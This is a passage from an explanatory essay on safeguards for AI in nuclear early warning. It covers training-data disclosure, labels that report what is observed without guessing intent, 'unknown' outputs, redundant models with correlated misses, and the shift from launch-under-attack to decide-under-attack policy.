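CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists shortcomings in training data among the ways AI could increase nuclear risk. One safeguard is to disclose where the data came from, as the Defense Innovation Unit already requires of its vendors. A useful record would show how many real launches of each missile type the model was trained on, and which intelligence estimates went into the simulations. Crews could then see, for example, that the label for a new missile was based on only three launches. But an adversary could use the same record to identify missiles missing from the training data, so governments would have to keep it secret.

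States would also find it hard to check each other's disclosures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors once used neutron measurements to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. No comparable measurement can show in advance what harm an AI system might do. Lin thinks a state could easily disguise the purpose of its code, even from inspectors on site.

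Another safeguard is to have the model label what is observed without interpreting it. Depp and Scharre give the example of a model trained to recognise a missile being fuelled, whose output should be "fueling" rather than "preparing to launch", which includes a guess about intent. Developers can also check the "fueling" label against images of real exercises.

Depp and Scharre also ask whether operators should have access to the raw data behind a model's output. Falcone and colleagues illustrate the danger with a fictional sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to assess a warning and can no longer see the raw data. But access helps only if operators have time to use it, and Tamburrini points out that checking an AI's output may use up the time the AI was supposed to save. If a model saves 30 seconds but a proper check takes 45, the crew loses 15 seconds.

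A model should also be able to output "unknown", so that it doesn't have to label a new North Korean missile as Russian or Chinese. Developers can test this by leaving one missile type out of the training data and counting how often the model outputs "unknown" for that type. But crews would then receive the hardest cases at short notice. Depp and Scharre warn that people who passively watch a machine for hours can't be expected to take over suddenly when it fails. Crews would therefore need regular practice with such cases, which unusual fires and re-entering debris could provide.

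The US military already checks satellite warnings against radar. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also use two independent AI systems with different algorithms and training data. If each system misses a share p of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρ p(1 − p)

If two models each miss 1 percent of attacks, both will miss the same attack in one case out of 10,000 when their misses are uncorrelated, and in about 31 out of 10,000 when the correlation is 0.3. Training the models on different simulations doesn't guarantee a low correlation if both sets of simulations rest on the same intelligence estimates, and developers have no real attack data with which to measure the correlation.

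If an alarm requires both systems to agree, it fails whenever either one misses the attack, which happens in up to 2 percent of cases. A sensible compromise is to alert the crew when either system flags a possible attack, but to require confirmation from a different type of sensor before telling leaders that an attack is under way.

Governments can also reduce the harm a wrong warning could do. Falcone and colleagues explain that "launch under attack", a policy the United States adopted in 1979, required Minuteman missiles to launch within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. Because the launch sequence takes at least five minutes, this left at most 25 minutes for detection, assessment and a decision. They instead favour "decide under attack", which retired Admiral James Winnefeld proposed. Under this policy, the president could order a delayed retaliation and cancel it if the warning proved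 false. They argue that enough American missiles would survive a first strike to make this possible. But they acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack convincingly on several systems and then cut communications before the president could cancel the order.
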